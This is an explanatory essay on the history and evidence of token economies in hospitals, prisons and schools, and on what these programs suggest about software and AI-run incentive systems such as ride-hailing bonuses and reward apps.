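# What institutional token economies teach about AI systems that shape behavior through incentives

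## What a token economy is and which AI systems resemble one

A token economy is a program that gives people tokens for specified conduct and lets them exchange the tokens for goods, services or privileges. The token may be a plastic chip, a mark on a card or a point in a ledger. It has no use of its own, and people work for it because of what they can exchange it for. Psychologists opened the first programs under that name in American psychiatric hospitals in the early 1960s. Schools, prisons and group homes for delinquent youths adopted the method within a few years. The hospital programs dwindled from the 1980s. Software now does much of the same work. It counts what people do, scores it, and gives out pay, points or access according to the score. The older programs produced experiments, accounts of failure and court cases, which are useful evidence of what happens when someone else rewards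 a person's daily conduct.

### One day on a ward

Token economies rely on reinforcement, the central idea of psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning. *Of Rights and Reinforcers* (Wexler, 1974), a law professor's study of these programs, explains that an act becomes more frequent if desirable consequences follow it and less frequent if those consequences stop. A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the act it follows more frequent, so a treat that a patient does not care for is not a reinforcer, even if the staff think it is.

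A hypothetical patient has lived for years on a ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois, where the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran the founding token economy. Her tasks and purchases match Wexler's account of that ward, but the wages and prices are illustrative. In the morning she washes, dresses and combs her hair. An attendant checks her grooming against a written standard and gives her two tokens. Grooming is a *target behavior*, an act the program sets out to increase or reduce. Two tokens for finished grooming is a *contingency*, a rule that ties a reward to a stated act. She then earns six more tokens for an assigned hospital chore. In the afternoon she spends three on a supervised walk, and in the evening four on a movie. The walk and the movie are *back-up rewards* (behavior analysts say "back-up reinforcers"), which she can get only with tokens. She saves the last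 token toward something more expensive, perhaps the key to a locked cabinet for her belongings.

On many wards she could also have lost that last token, for shouting at another patient, for example. Behavior analysts call such a fine *response cost*. In *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings*, Ayllon recommends fines for places with many people, because a token program already has a way to collect them. He also warns that fines tend to work slowly and can provoke bad feeling, and he wants them used only alongside a program that builds good conduct through rewards.

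Staff give the patient a token instead of the walk itself mostly because of timing. The walk comes hours after the grooming, and a reward becomes less effective the longer it is delayed. The token arrives within seconds, and *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (Ayllon and Azrin, 1965) describes it as bridging that delay. Tokens also suit patients who want different things. *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon* (Milan, Wood and colleagues, 1974) advises offering as wide a range of back-up rewards, the things tokens buy, as possible, so that everyone finds something they want and nobody soon gets enough of it. It also points out that money works the same way.

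The woman's day follows three separate rules, which Allen and Kupfer call schedules in *Token Reinforcement*. One sets what she must do to get a token, another sets when she may spend tokens (for instance, only after lunch, when the ward store opens), and the third sets what each item costs. The *operator* is whoever sets and runs such a system, here the hospital. A *participant* is anyone whose conduct the system rewards, here the woman, whether or not they agreed to take part. The operator can change any one rule without changing the others. If the store opened only on Fridays, her wages and the prices would stay the same, but she would have to wait and save.

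### From Anna State Hospital to schools and prisons

None of the elements of the Anna program was quite new when it began in 1961. Some schools and prisons in the early nineteenth century ran point systems that rewarded good conduct with privileges. Allen and Kupfer recount that in the 1930s, researchers at the Yerkes Primate Center taught chimpanzees to earn coin-like tokens and exchange them for food.

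Ayllon and Azrin added a working system for a whole ward. Their patients were women with chronic psychosis, and according to Wexler, the two psychologists were troubled by the apathy and dependence that long confinement had caused. They gave patients tokens for self-care and hospital chores. To find back-up rewards, they watched what patients did when nothing stopped them, then let them exchange tokens for the chance to do it. They also described each task in terms an attendant could check by looking, so that people without training in psychology could run the program day to day.

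They tested it with a *reversal design*, an experiment that starts a program, suspends it and restarts it to see whether behavior changes each time. In six experiments, the behavior they had paid for fell considerably when payment stopped and rose at once when it resumed. This is good evidence that the tokens caused the behavior, and equally good evidence that the patients had not, in those months, acquired habits that could last without them.

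The next well-known program opened in a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California. Atthowe (1981), who ran it with the psychologist Leonard Krasner, recalls that patients on one of the hospital's forgotten back wards earned tokens for looking after themselves, joining activities and talking to others. They spent the tokens on cigarettes and passes. One man with active delusions, who had been in the hospital for 44 years, saved his tokens for a long leave. He went to see his old neighborhood in Texas, found it covered in concrete and slept in the Fort Worth bus depot. He came back on time, although most of the staff had expected never to see him again.

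Token economies spread next to schools. Ayllon describes programs that taught reading, arithmetic and table manners to children with intellectual disabilities, and others that ordinary schools used to settle unruly classes. At Achievement Place, a home in Lawrence, Kansas, a married couple lived with a few boys whom parents and courts thought out of control, and ran the household on a point system. Athabasca University's *Behaviors and the Number of Points That They Earned or Lost* lists 500 points a day for a neat room, 5 to 10 for each page a boy read, and a loss of 20 to 50 for each aggressive remark. The full list was posted on a bulletin board in the living room. In an example from Athabasca University's *Token Economies*, a boy exchanged 150 of Monday's points for the right to watch television on Tuesday. By those figures, he could earn enough points by reading 15 to 30 pages.

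Prisons had their own reason to try token economies. Milan and colleagues argue that prisons run almost wholly on threats, and that inmates learn from this to deceive, avoid and resent the staff. Rewarding good conduct with tokens might keep order with less damage. Researchers tried it at a federal training school for boys in Washington, on an Army hospital ward for delinquent soldiers, and, between 1970 and 1972, on a cellblock of adult felons at Draper Correctional Center in Alabama, the program Milan and colleagues report. A harsher federal program for troublesome prisoners, START, was soon challenged in court.

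By the end of the 1970s, about 110 token economy programs for people with severe mental illness were running in the United States and Western Europe. In 1978 a commission of the American Psychological Association spoke of thousands of undocumented programs and feared that many were in nursing homes, detention centers and state institutions. The commission's figure was an impression, not a count, but if it is even roughly right, the published studies describe a small and probably well-run minority.

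### Why the hospitals gave them up

Token economies declined even though controlled trials had by then found them effective with long-stay patients. The main reason is that, over about three decades, American states moved psychiatric patients out of large hospitals and into community care, where the token programs were not continued. A program could need months or years to reach its full effect, while insurers and governments pressed for the shortest possible stays. Outside the hospital, clinicians also found it hard to identify rewards they controlled.

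Staff were another obstacle. Many professionals had trained in schools of thought that traced mental illness to inner conflict, and they thought paying patients to wash missed the point. Atthowe and his colleagues spent four months winning over the Palo Alto staff before they could start, and he still concluded that the staff could sabotage the program at any time. He advised rewarding the staff even more than the patients. *Token economy systems* (Hall and Baker, 1973), which surveyed existing programs in Britain by questionnaire, reported that the breakdown rate was already fairly high. The causes it lists include poor selection of patients, poor choice and training of nurses, and an undefined role for the supervising psychologist. These management failures provide little evidence about whether tokens change behavior.

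In 1974, Wexler thought token economies attractive partly because they were relatively cheap and ward attendants could run them, but later accounts attribute their disappearance to expense. Both can be true, because an attendant's wage is small compared with the cost of training every shift to apply the rules consistently and of stocking rewards that suit each patient.

In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), a federal court in Alabama held that psychiatric patients had a right to many of the comforts that token wards had offered as rewards. The ruling made those comforts *baseline entitlements*, things a person must have whatever their conduct, so operators could no longer make patients earn them. The reputation of token economies also suffered. *Use of a token economy with seriously mentally ill patients* (1995) sets out criticisms that may explain why so few clinicians adopted the treatment despite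 its good record, including that it humiliates patients, ignores their individual needs and produces gains that do not carry over to other places.

The method survived elsewhere. Allen and Kupfer call token programs near-universal among today's behavior analysts, and clinics that treat drug addiction use a similar method, giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs. Some hospitals dropped the tokens but kept the levels of privileges. At Western State Hospital in Washington State, patients on the civil wards move up through such levels. Patients at the lowest level may leave the ward only for medical treatment, on a special order, and those at the next level may go out to a courtyard for fresh air with a staff escort.

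Software largely removes two of these obstacles, the labor and the problem of patients moving out. No nurse has to notice that a patient has washed and hand over a token, and the software applies its rule the same way on every shift. It can also keep working after patients leave, because they take their phones home. The legal and moral objections remain, and an operator outside an institution still has few rewards to give or refuse.

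### A test for software

To count as a counterpart of the token ward, software must measure what people do, turn the measurement into a score, and change their rewards or access according to the score. It may also adjust its own rule as results come in. A program that only applies a fixed table of points is an automated token economy and contains no meaningful AI. In an *AI-run incentive system*, a learned or statistical model decides who gets which reward or access.

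The difference is in the *reward policy*, the rule that maps what the operator knows about a person to the reward it offers. The simplest ward has a wage list, a function *w(a)* in which pay depends only on the act *a*, so everyone who does the same act gets the same pay. A learned policy is closer to *w(a, x)*, where *x* is whatever the system has recorded about the person, such as past responses, hours and location, so two people can do the same thing on the same day and receive different offers.

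Ayllon calls the procedures of behavior therapy self-correcting: the therapist tailors the treatment to the individual, measures its effect, and restructures it if it fails. A person made those corrections and could say what had changed, whereas software can revise its offers after every response, for millions of people separately. Milan and colleagues also held that a proper token economy needs an explicit statement, open to public scrutiny, of what staff and participants expect of each other. The boys at Achievement Place could read theirs on the living-room wall, but a learned policy may exist only as numbers inside a model, with no list for people to read.

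Ride-hailing pay fully qualifies as an AI-run token economy when the company logs a driver's trips, offers a bonus for reaching a target, and lets a model choose which driver sees which offer. A health app that pays a flat rate per thousand steps measures, scores and rewards behavior, but it is AI-run only if a model varies the size or timing of the payment from one user to the next. School tutoring software that awards points for correct answers qualifies on the same condition, provided students can exchange the points for something, such as game time, rather than just receive them as marks.

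A plain recommendation feed is a borderline case. It tracks what viewers do in detail, scores it, changes what they see, and constantly revises its rule. But it reinforces their behavior without stating a target behavior or how to earn a reward, and the next video is not something they set out to earn. The feed is much closer to a token economy for the people who make the videos, because it grants or withholds an audience based on how their work performs, and many of them earn a living from that audience.

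### Closed and open settings

The ward and the app differ most in how much the operator controls. A *closed setting* is a place, such as a locked ward or prison, whose operator controls most of what a person can obtain. Milan and colleagues write that staff decisions are absolute in most institutions, and that staff control, directly or indirectly, virtually everything that could reward an inmate. Inmates also have to stay when the staff go home at the end of the day. In an *open setting*, people can leave, and they can get most of what they want elsewhere.

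Milan and colleagues warn that a back-up reward is of little use if people can get it for free outside the program. Wexler concludes that a reward system has to begin with deprivation. On a ward, the operator can create that deprivation by taking something away and selling it back for tokens. The maker of a step-counting app can't take away its users' walks, meals or evenings, so it can only offer something extra, and anyone who finds the extra too small will delete the app. The same size of reward should therefore have a weaker effect in an open setting, and results from wards should be adjusted downward before they are applied there.

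Token economies can still work in open settings. Athabasca University's *Token Economies* describes a scheme at two open-pit mines that gave workers trading stamps for safe conduct, such as working without an injury that kept them off the job. Workers could exchange the stamps for any of several thousand items at nearby redemption stores. The scheme ran for more than ten years and saved far more on injuries than it cost. The miners had wages and lives outside the program, and they valued the stamps without anyone having to deprive them of anything.

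An employer, however, has more power over people than an app maker does, and a platform that someone depends on for income falls somewhere between the ward and the app. Drivers can log off at any moment, which patients at Anna could not do, but whether that is a realistic option depends on what other income they have. The bonus is a small extra for someone who drives on Saturdays for spare cash, while for someone with a car loan and no other work, the same software determines how much money there is for food that week.

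## How much token rewards changed behavior, and for whom

Token programs usually changed behavior while they ran, often by a wide margin. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the tokens, because the programs also introduced clear rules, daily checks and more staff attention. A few studies tried to separate these influences.

### Starting, stopping and starting again

The reversal design that Ayllon and Azrin used at Anna State Hospital compares people's behavior with their own earlier behavior. If a behavior falls when the tokens stop and rises when they resume, another cause, such as a new drug or a change of season, could explain the pattern only if it came and went on the same dates. Each repetition makes that coincidence less likely. The method needs no untreated group, so it can be used with a single ward or even a single patient.

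The main weakness of the reversal design is that it detects only effects that reverse. If the tokens had given the women at Anna lasting habits, the women would have kept working during the suspension, and the experimenters could not have told whether the tokens or something else had caused the improvement. A reversal may also remove more than the payment. If attendants stop checking and praising patients' work when they stop handing out tokens, the experimenters cannot tell which loss changed the patients' behavior.

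Group totals conceal something else. At Anna, 8 of the 44 patients, or 18 percent, did not respond to the tokens.

### Free tokens and earned tokens

The cellblock experiment at Draper Correctional Center came closest to isolating the effect of token payments. Milan and colleagues took the men through 13 phases. Every morning, each man was expected to get up on time, make his bed, clean the space around it and look neat. An officer or researcher checked these four tasks against posted criteria, told each man what he had missed, let him correct it and praised finished work. The checks and praise continued in nearly every phase while the token rules changed. When two raters scored the same men side by side, they agreed 96 percent of the time.

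The exception was a nine-day phase that the cellblock's officer had asked for, insisting that he could get better results his own way. The researchers let him threaten, curse and hand out extra work. The men completed 63.7 percent of their tasks, against 66.4 percent before and 68.6 percent after, and both differences could be due to chance. The officer could not use his strongest sanction, the disciplinary report, so the phase was a reasonable test of these methods but not of prison discipline as a whole.

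In three of the later phases, each man received 240 points a day, 60 for each of the four tasks, whether or not he had done any of them. The rest of the economy continued, and he still needed points to enter the television room or the poolroom and to buy cigarettes. The table lists the phases in order.

| What the men received for the morning tasks | Days | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and feedback only (including the nine days of threats) | 25 | 65.8% |
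| Tokens whether or not they did the tasks | 35 | 74.7% |
| Tokens only for completed tasks | 28 | 86.0% |
| Tokens only for completed tasks, at two rates of pay | 35 | 89.6% and 93.6% |
| Tokens whether or not they did the tasks | 28 | 78.1% |
| No tokens for these tasks | 12 | 65.0% |
| Tokens whether or not they did the tasks | 14 | 67.4% |
| Tokens only for completed tasks | 177 | 94.1% |

With praise and feedback alone, the men did about two-thirds of the tasks. Free tokens produced little lasting improvement, but when the men had to earn tokens, they did more than 90 percent. Milan and colleagues tested these differences as if each day were an independent observation, which overstates their certainty because the same men were measured every day. But the completion rate rose both times the men had to start earning their tokens and fell when the tokens became free again. The second rise,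 from 67.4 to 94.1 percent, lasted for months and is evident without those tests.

The men completed 74.7 percent of their tasks in the first free-token phase, but the rate fell from 82.0 percent in the first half to 66.9 percent in the second, which is where they had started. An evaluator who stopped after two weeks would have credited the tokens with a 16-point gain that did not come from having to earn them. Any company that adds rewards to an app runs the same risk if it measures the gain in launch month.

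The average for the final phase is also misleading. It rose slowly over the 177 days while some men left the cellblock and others took their places, but the 14 who stayed throughout did not improve significantly. An operator who tracks the average conduct of active users will likewise see an apparent improvement whenever people who dislike the rewards drop out, even if the remaining users behave no better than before.

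The token payments were also less efficient than one might infer from the 94 percent completion rate. The men had done 65.8 percent of the tasks without pay, so roughly seven in ten tokens in the final phase paid for work the prison was already getting. A learned reward policy could reduce this waste by paying only people whose conduct the payment changes, but a man who had always made his bed would then get nothing for it.

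### Why free rewards should not work

A recent theoretical paper offers an explanation for the failure of free tokens. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, applies the mathematics of reinforcement learning to teaching programs for autistic people, including token economies. The relevant quantity is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ*P* = *P*(reward | act) − *P*(reward | no act)

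When the Draper men had to earn their tokens, a completed task brought the reward for certain and an uncompleted one brought nothing, so Δ*P* was 1 − 0 = 1. When the tokens came anyway, it was 1 − 1 = 0. Cesarano places Δ*P* in a product that gives the expected change in a person's tendency to repeat an act:

expected change = *α* × *d* × *u* × *m* × Δ*P*

In this condensed notation, *α* is how readily the person is learning at that stage, and *d* is a discount factor that shrinks as the delay grows between the act and the first reliable sign of a reward, such as a token. The worth of the reward is *u*, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much the person wants it at that moment. Because the terms multiply, the result is zero if any term is zero, however large the reward. For example, doubling a man's pay still gives zero if he gets it regardless of what he does.

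Cesarano presents this as a hypothesis about learning, with nine predictions for others to test. But the men at Draper already knew how to make a bed. The tokens gave them a reason to do it, which may be why some changed within days. The product is still useful as a list of the ways a reward can fail.

### When the control group caught up

A trial with hospital patients points the other way from the Draper results, which suggest that earning tokens is what matters and attention adds nothing. In *A controlled evaluation of token economy procedures with chronic schizophrenic patients*, Hall, Baker and Hutchinson (1977) divided 18 long-stay patients into three matched groups. One group stayed on its old ward without treatment. The other two moved to a token ward, where nurses praised good conduct and told patients how they were doing. One of these groups earned its tokens, and the other received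 a matched number regardless of conduct.

Patients who earned their tokens had an immediate advantage in three areas of behavior over patients who got them free. The advantage disappeared over 15 months because the patients with free tokens improved more slowly but kept improving. Only social withdrawal, appearance and daily routine improved significantly. Hall and colleagues suspected that the researchers' suggestions and instructions to the nurses accounted for much of the change in patients.

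The trial had so few patients in each group that it could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit from earning tokens, but its length makes it hard to dismiss. The free-token phases at Draper lasted at most 35 days, too short for slow gains from praise to appear, although performance was falling in the first of them. The prisoners and patients also differed. A prisoner who leaves his bed unmade has usually decided not to bother, and a token changes that decision. A patient who has been withdrawn for years may need someone to notice him for months, and tokens give a nurse an occasion to do so several times a day. On this reading, earned tokens change behavior faster, and attention can produce much of the same change later, at least in neglected people.

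A paid exercise app combines money with feedback such as graphs, streaks and reminders. To find out what the money adds, its operator would have to compare users paid for exercising with users who get the same app without payment and users who get the same sums whatever they do, over many months. A company can run that comparison with thousands of users, whereas Hall and colleagues had 18 patients.

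### Paul and Lentz

The most impressive result in the field comes from *Psychosocial Treatment of the Chronic Mental Patient* (1977), in which the psychologists Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz compared three groups of 28 severely disabled long-stay patients. One group entered a token program. Another entered *milieu therapy*, in which staff treat the ward as a community, give patients a say in its rules, keep them busy and expect more of them. The third stayed in ordinary hospital care, which was mainly custodial.

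Paul and Lentz trained the same staff to run both active programs and rotated them between the two units, so that neither program had the better nurses. Observers used standard checklists to record what patients and staff were doing at sampled moments through the day. The researchers could then check that staff were following each program and judge patients' improvement without relying on nurses' impressions.

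*Institutional Care Takes a Turn for the Better*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, gives the figures students usually see. After four and a half years, 98 percent of the token patients had left the hospital, against 71 percent of the milieu patients and 45 percent of those in custodial care. With 28 patients in each group, neither 98 nor 45 percent is possible. For example, 27 patients would be 96 percent and 28 would be 100. Paul and Lentz probably also counted patients who later filled beds freed by those who left. The ranking of the programs is not in doubt, but the usual claim of "98 percent of 28 patients" is wrong.

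Most of the token patients were released to sheltered-care facilities, where staff remained on hand. That was a real change for people whom hospitals had kept for years, but they had not recovered, and few were living independently. Nearly half of the custodial group also left, during years when states were emptying their hospitals, so not every discharge can be credited to the tokens.

Milieu therapy, with its activity, attention and higher expectations, beat custodial care by 26 percentage points, and the token program beat milieu therapy by another 27. If the figures are taken at face value, about half of the token program's advantage over custodial care came from things a good ward could provide without tokens. The other half came from the token program as a whole, which also taught skills step by step and praised each success. Paul and Lentz did not test tokens alone, so their result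 supports a demanding, closely supervised program that included tokens.

### Before and after

Most token programs had no comparison group. Administrators tended to enroll the whole ward, so they could compare patients' behavior only with the same patients' past behavior. Macmillan points out that changes in the building or a general increase in staff attention could produce the same improvement.

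*The Impact of a Token Economy on Injuries and Negative Events* (LePage, 1999) is a careful example of this weaker kind of study, done on an acute ward, a setting researchers had largely neglected. It compared two four-month periods on a 24-bed unit in a rural state hospital, before and after the unit introduced tokens. Patients earned ink stamps for attending groups, keeping their rooms clean and meeting personal goals, and spent them on extra smoke breaks, movies and trips to the canteen. Staff counted deliberate injuries that needed at least a medical examination, absences without leave, and uses of emergency medication. The total fell 43 percent, from 129 to 73, while the number of patient days hardly changed. The share of days with at least one such incident fell from 46 to 31 percent. Use of emergency medication rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

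The hospital achieved this large fall without extra staff or money, but the program may not have caused it. The two periods covered different seasons, October to January and April to July, and the staff had just been trained in how to respond to patients. The hospital had also chosen this unit because its incident rate was persistently higher than elsewhere, and unusually bad figures often improve by themselves. Four months of figures from its five other units would have shown whether the whole hospital was becoming calmer. Even if the program did cause the fall, rewards may not explain all of it, because a patient who hit or threatened someone lost every unspent token and could not leave the unit for 72 hours.

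Dashboards that compare this quarter's conduct with last quarter's have the same defects, and the case for a proper comparison is stronger when the operator also sells the system.

### A prison trial in Italy

Most token research in adult prisons dates from the 1970s. A warden in Italy revived it when he asked a behavior analyst for a simple way to reduce violence. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* (Pascale, Pritchard and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which involved 16 men in a maximum-security prison. Each man earned a token, a blue sticker with a smiley face, for every day he did not attack anyone, injure himself or destroy property. Behavior analysts call this differential reinforcement of other behavior, or DRO. Each evening staff asked every man how he had behaved, praised accurate answers and corrected false ones. Seven stickers bought pastries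 on Saturday, and a perfect record throughout the program earned an extra phone call home and a small party.

Before the program, every man committed an act of aggression on every recorded day. Aggression stopped entirely in all four groups, from the 24th day of the study in the first group and after the 12th day in the last. The men's average self-rated happiness rose from 2.1 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

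To rule out coincidence, the researchers started the four groups at different times, a method called a *multiple baseline design*. If each group improves only when its own turn comes, an outside event is an unlikely cause. But the prison wanted short waits, so the groups started only one day apart, and the men all lived together and could talk. Pascale and colleagues concede that the men may have been acting on what they had already heard from each other. They also started the stickers and the nightly self-report together, so they cannot tell which one worked. A weekly pastry seems unlikely to stop a man from choking his neighbor. The program also included a contract, a nightly conversation about his conduct and the prospect of calling his family, which might do more.

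### What the pooled studies add

Pascale and colleagues also cite a 2014 review by Gendreau and co-workers of 29 prison studies from 1965 to 2004, all but one of them on token economies. The targeted behaviors improved by an average of 54 percent. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Token Economy Practices in K-5 Educational Settings* (2021) pooled 24 studies of kindergarten through fifth grade, published between 2000 and 2019. Teachers have used token systems widely enough for the method to count as an evidence-based way of managing a class, but earlier results had varied with the type of classroom. The reviewers therefore compared general with special education and coded eight program features, including the kind of token, the kind of reward, the use of fines, and whether children earned individually or as a group.

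Such coding depends on researchers describing their programs fully, and most did not. *Token Economy* (Ivy, Meindl and colleagues, 2017) examined 96 articles published between 2000 and 2015 and found that only 18 described every main component in enough detail for someone else to replicate it. An average effect across such studies therefore combines programs that share a name but may work differently. A school that reads of a good result often cannot find out how many tokens a child earned, or how long the child waited to spend them. Learned reward policies make this problem worse, because the terms differ between users and change from week to week. For others to check its results, an operator would have to save each version of the policy and a log of the offers each version made.

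### Who gained, and in what

The patients who improved most in the trial by Hall and colleagues were those who were most deteriorated at the start. Similarly, according to the American treatment guidance in *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia*, token programs suit long-term hospital and residential care, particularly for residents who are withdrawn, unmotivated and struggling with daily routines. This pattern arises partly because a patient who already washes every day cannot improve at washing, and because people at their worst tend to recover somewhat anyway. But it also fits the idea that tokens help most where ordinary life has stopped giving people reasons to act.

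*A Review of Token Economy Treatment Programs for Psychiatric Inpatients*, from 1975, considered only studies with some form of control. Nearly all of them concerned chronic schizophrenia, so they provide little evidence about anyone else. The effects were strongest on hospital work, personal care and some psychotic behaviors. Studies of preparing patients for life outside the hospital had favorable results but were poorly designed, and almost none examined how the tokens interacted with the patients' drugs. The typical user of a rewards app has a job, a family and many other reasons to be active, and so is a poor match for the patients on whom the method worked best.

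The term "psychotic behaviors" can also mislead. Macmillan recounts the case of John, a middle-aged patient who believed he was the United States government and spoke as "we." Staff began giving him tokens only when he called himself John, and after a few months he did. In private he explained that he needed cigarettes: "If we told her the truth, no cigarettes." Critics conclude that he was as ill as before. Behaviorists answer that he had at least learned the consequences of what he said, which might be a step toward doubting it. Both sides agree that the tokens changed the answer he gave to a nurse.

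Individual records from Draper show that an average can hide large differences even among people who respond. An inmate identified as J.C. improved sharply as soon as the token economy opened, while the tokens were still free, and changed little when he had to earn them. J.D. ignored the free tokens and improved markedly once he had to earn them. Milan and colleagues found that both men changed in the same direction over the whole experiment, but warned against using group figures to predict how much any one man would change.

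### Whose fault is it when nothing happens?

Behavior analysts can attribute the lack of change in the eight patients at Anna to the program. Because a reinforcer is defined by its effect on behavior, they would conclude that the staff had not yet found one for each patient, had given tokens too late, or had not made clear which behavior earned them. *Use of a token economy with seriously mentally ill patients* defends the method along these lines, rejecting as a misconception the claim that it cannot be adapted to individual patients.

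When a token program fails, the fault is often in the program. Moore and colleagues examined an ineffective one in a psychiatric hospital in 2001 and found that patients waited too long to exchange their tokens, and that the rules staff rewarded patients for following included "be nice" and "follow directions." Nobody could reliably earn a token under such rules, and blaming the patients would have left the rules in place. Looking for the fault in the program is a good habit for staff, because they can change a rule much more easily than they can change a patient.

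No result could disprove the general claim that every patient will respond to the right reward. If a patient responds, the program works, and if she doesn't, the staff should keep trying other rewards. They would never have to conclude that she can't do the task, or that she understood the offer and turned it down.

On a ward, the staff's patience and the contents of the store limited how far rewards could be adjusted to get a response. These limits are weaker for an individually tuned system, which can follow every ignored offer with a larger bonus, a different reward or another hour of the day. In Cesarano's product, one way to raise the response is to wait until *m* is high, which happens when people are short of what the operator is offering. For a driver with a car loan, that may be the week before the payment is due. A model trained to maximize response can learn to make its offers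 then, even if nobody at the company meant to exploit the debt.

A driver who has ignored ten bonuses may want a better one or may want the evening off, and the response data look the same in both cases. The operator therefore has to ask her, or decide in advance how many ignored bonuses it will take to stop the offers.

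## How prices, wages and savings steer people

A person may ignore a reward because they can do without it. A patient who has saved many tokens can skip a chore that a patient with none has to do. The ward's operator sets both wages and prices, so it strongly influences how many patients can afford to skip chores.

### How long savings last

A patient's *income* is the number of tokens she receives in a given period, her *spending* is the number she exchanges, and her *savings* are what she keeps. Suppose she earns 20 tokens a day and spends 12 on a private room, coffee and television. She saves 8 a day and has 80 after ten days. Dividing her savings by her daily spending gives the time she could go on living this way without doing anything the ward pays for:

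80 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.7 days

At current prices, a patient's 80 saved tokens last almost a week. If the hospital raises its prices so that the same daily purchases cost 18 tokens, her savings last only about 4.4 days (80 ÷ 18). She loses more than two days of independence without being fined. She also saves only 2 tokens a day after the increase, so she would need 40 days to save another 80.

Raising wages at the same time does not fully protect her. If the hospital doubles both the original wages and the original prices, she earns 40 tokens a day and spends 24, so a day's work buys what it did before. But her old 80 tokens now last only 3.3 days, because inflation on a ward reduces the value of what people have saved.

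Staff had reason to care about savings, because a patient who had saved enough tokens could get her coffee whether or not she washed that day, much like the Draper men in the weeks when their tokens came free. The psychologist Robin Winkler, who ran ward experiments on savings in the early 1970s, found that patients did less of the paid work as their savings grew. In a 1982 review of token economies, the psychologist Alan Kazdin listed remedies. Staff can cap savings, raise prices, hold sales, put expiry dates on tokens, or stock the store with a wider choice of goods.

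All of these get patients to spend saved tokens, but patients would care which one was used. A sale or a better store gives a patient a reason to spend, and she can ignore it. A cap, an expiry date or a price rise reduces what she can do with tokens she has already earned. The Palo Alto patient who went back to Texas had saved for a long leave, and a cap on savings of a few days' wages would have kept him on the ward.

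Raising prices may not affect saving much. In *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* (2026), six pigeons pecked one key to earn tokens and another to open a period when they could exchange them for food. How many tokens they saved depended mainly on the work needed to earn a token, the work needed to open the exchange, and the size of the wage. It depended much less on the price of food in tokens or on whether the birds got some tokens free. They ate less whenever the work or the price increased. Six pigeons are weak evidence about hospital patients, but a ward store with short opening hours would also make people save, whatever the price of coffee.

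### Why higher pay can mean less work

Savings, like any income that doesn't depend on work, let a person consume today without working today. Economists have tested how such income affects effort. Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, treated token wards and animal cages as places to test economic theory on individuals rather than on the combined data in national statistics.

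The simplest case has one job and one good. If *W* is the number of times a subject presses a lever, *r* the amount of drink earned per press and *C* the total earned, then

*C* = *rW*

Kagel and Battalio plotted earlier data of this kind for a rat and for a human subject, both working for alcohol. For both, raising a low wage brought more work, but raising it past a certain point brought less. Economists call this a backward-bending labor supply. The curve had appeared in textbooks for years, but Kagel and Battalio knew of no earlier example from an individual worker. Work falls at high wages because subjects who can get all the alcohol they want with fewer presses stop sooner. A hospital that responds to falling output by raising wages may therefore reduce it further, particularly if its patients have little to buy.

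Kagel and Battalio then worked with four pigeons that pecked for food. They gave each bird half its usual food for free and halved its wage, the food it earned per peck, so the same number of pecks would still bring it the same total amount of food. All four chose to peck less, although that meant eating less. The pattern held at other wage levels except the very highest, where the birds behaved erratically. An operator who cares only about output could conclude from this that they should guarantee as little as possible and pay by the piece.

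Other results should worry anyone who plans to adjust prices often. Kagel and Battalio changed prices and then changed them back, as in the reversal experiments at Anna. Consumption usually returned toward its old level, but often not all the way. One rat, choosing between root beer and Tom Collins mix, drank a significantly different amount of root beer after the original price was restored than it had before, which suggests that it had formed a habit. In another study, after sudden large changes in the relative prices of food and water, hungry, thirsty rats spent less than their allowance and lost weight, which economic theory had not led the researchers to expect.

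### The price at which people give up

A price in tokens means little by itself. If a half-hour chore pays 6 tokens and a walk costs 3, the walk costs fifteen minutes of work. The hospital can double that by charging 6 tokens for the walk or by paying 3 for the chore. It can also leave both alone and make the walk half as long. Behavior analysts compare such arrangements by *unit price*, the work required for each unit of reward:

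unit price = (work per token × tokens per reward) ÷ size of the reward

People and animals seem to respond more to the ratio of work to reward than to the amount of either. Kagel and Battalio cite a study in which rats pressed a lever 5 times for 5 licks of water, 10 times for 10, or 20 times for 20. They worked about equally hard in all three cases as long as the lever was close to the water. *Extending Token Economy Systems with the Operant Demand Framework* (Levins and Gilroy, 2024) compared schedules that gave a token for every response, for every second response, or for every two responses on average. When the overall price was the same, participants worked at broadly similar rates, yet most clearly preferred some schedules to others. An operator can therefore give people the schedule they like with little or no loss of work. It can also hide a price rise by changing the part of the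 ratio that people watch least.

A *demand curve* shows how much a person still buys as an experimenter raises the unit price step by step. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* (Kim, Shawler and Gilroy, 2026), a review of 31 experiments, illustrates it with a child who does math problems to earn breaks. The figures below are invented to show the curve's usual shape.

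| Problems required per break | Breaks the child earns | Problems done in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

At first the child works harder to protect his breaks. Somewhere past 5 problems he starts giving them up, and at 20 he stops. If *P* is the price and *Q* the number of breaks, he does *P* × *Q* problems, and a small price rise changes that total at the rate

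d(*PQ*)/d*P* = *Q*(1 + *ε*)

Here *ε* is the *elasticity* of demand, the percentage change in *Q* when *P* rises by one percent. A higher price makes him work more when *ε* is between 0 and −1, and less when *ε* is below −1.

Clinicians use the curve to judge how far they can thin out rewards before a treatment stops working. Kim and colleagues found such methods spreading, with nine of the 31 experiments using unit prices, compared with three of 22 studies in an earlier review. The curve also shows that a reward people love when it takes little work to earn may not keep them working when it takes a lot. Simply asking people what they prefer would miss this. A company could use the same curve to find the least it can pay before people quit. It would not need a laboratory, because every offer a worker accepts or declines adds a point to her curve.

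It is unclear whether the curves measured in clinics apply to open settings. Only one of the 31 experiments compared people who could get a reward elsewhere with people who could not. Free access to snacks before a session disrupted participants' work for snacks, but their work for tokens stayed fairly steady. In open settings, tokens that buy many things probably keep people working more reliably than any single reward does, but one experiment is weak evidence.

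### One rate for everyone

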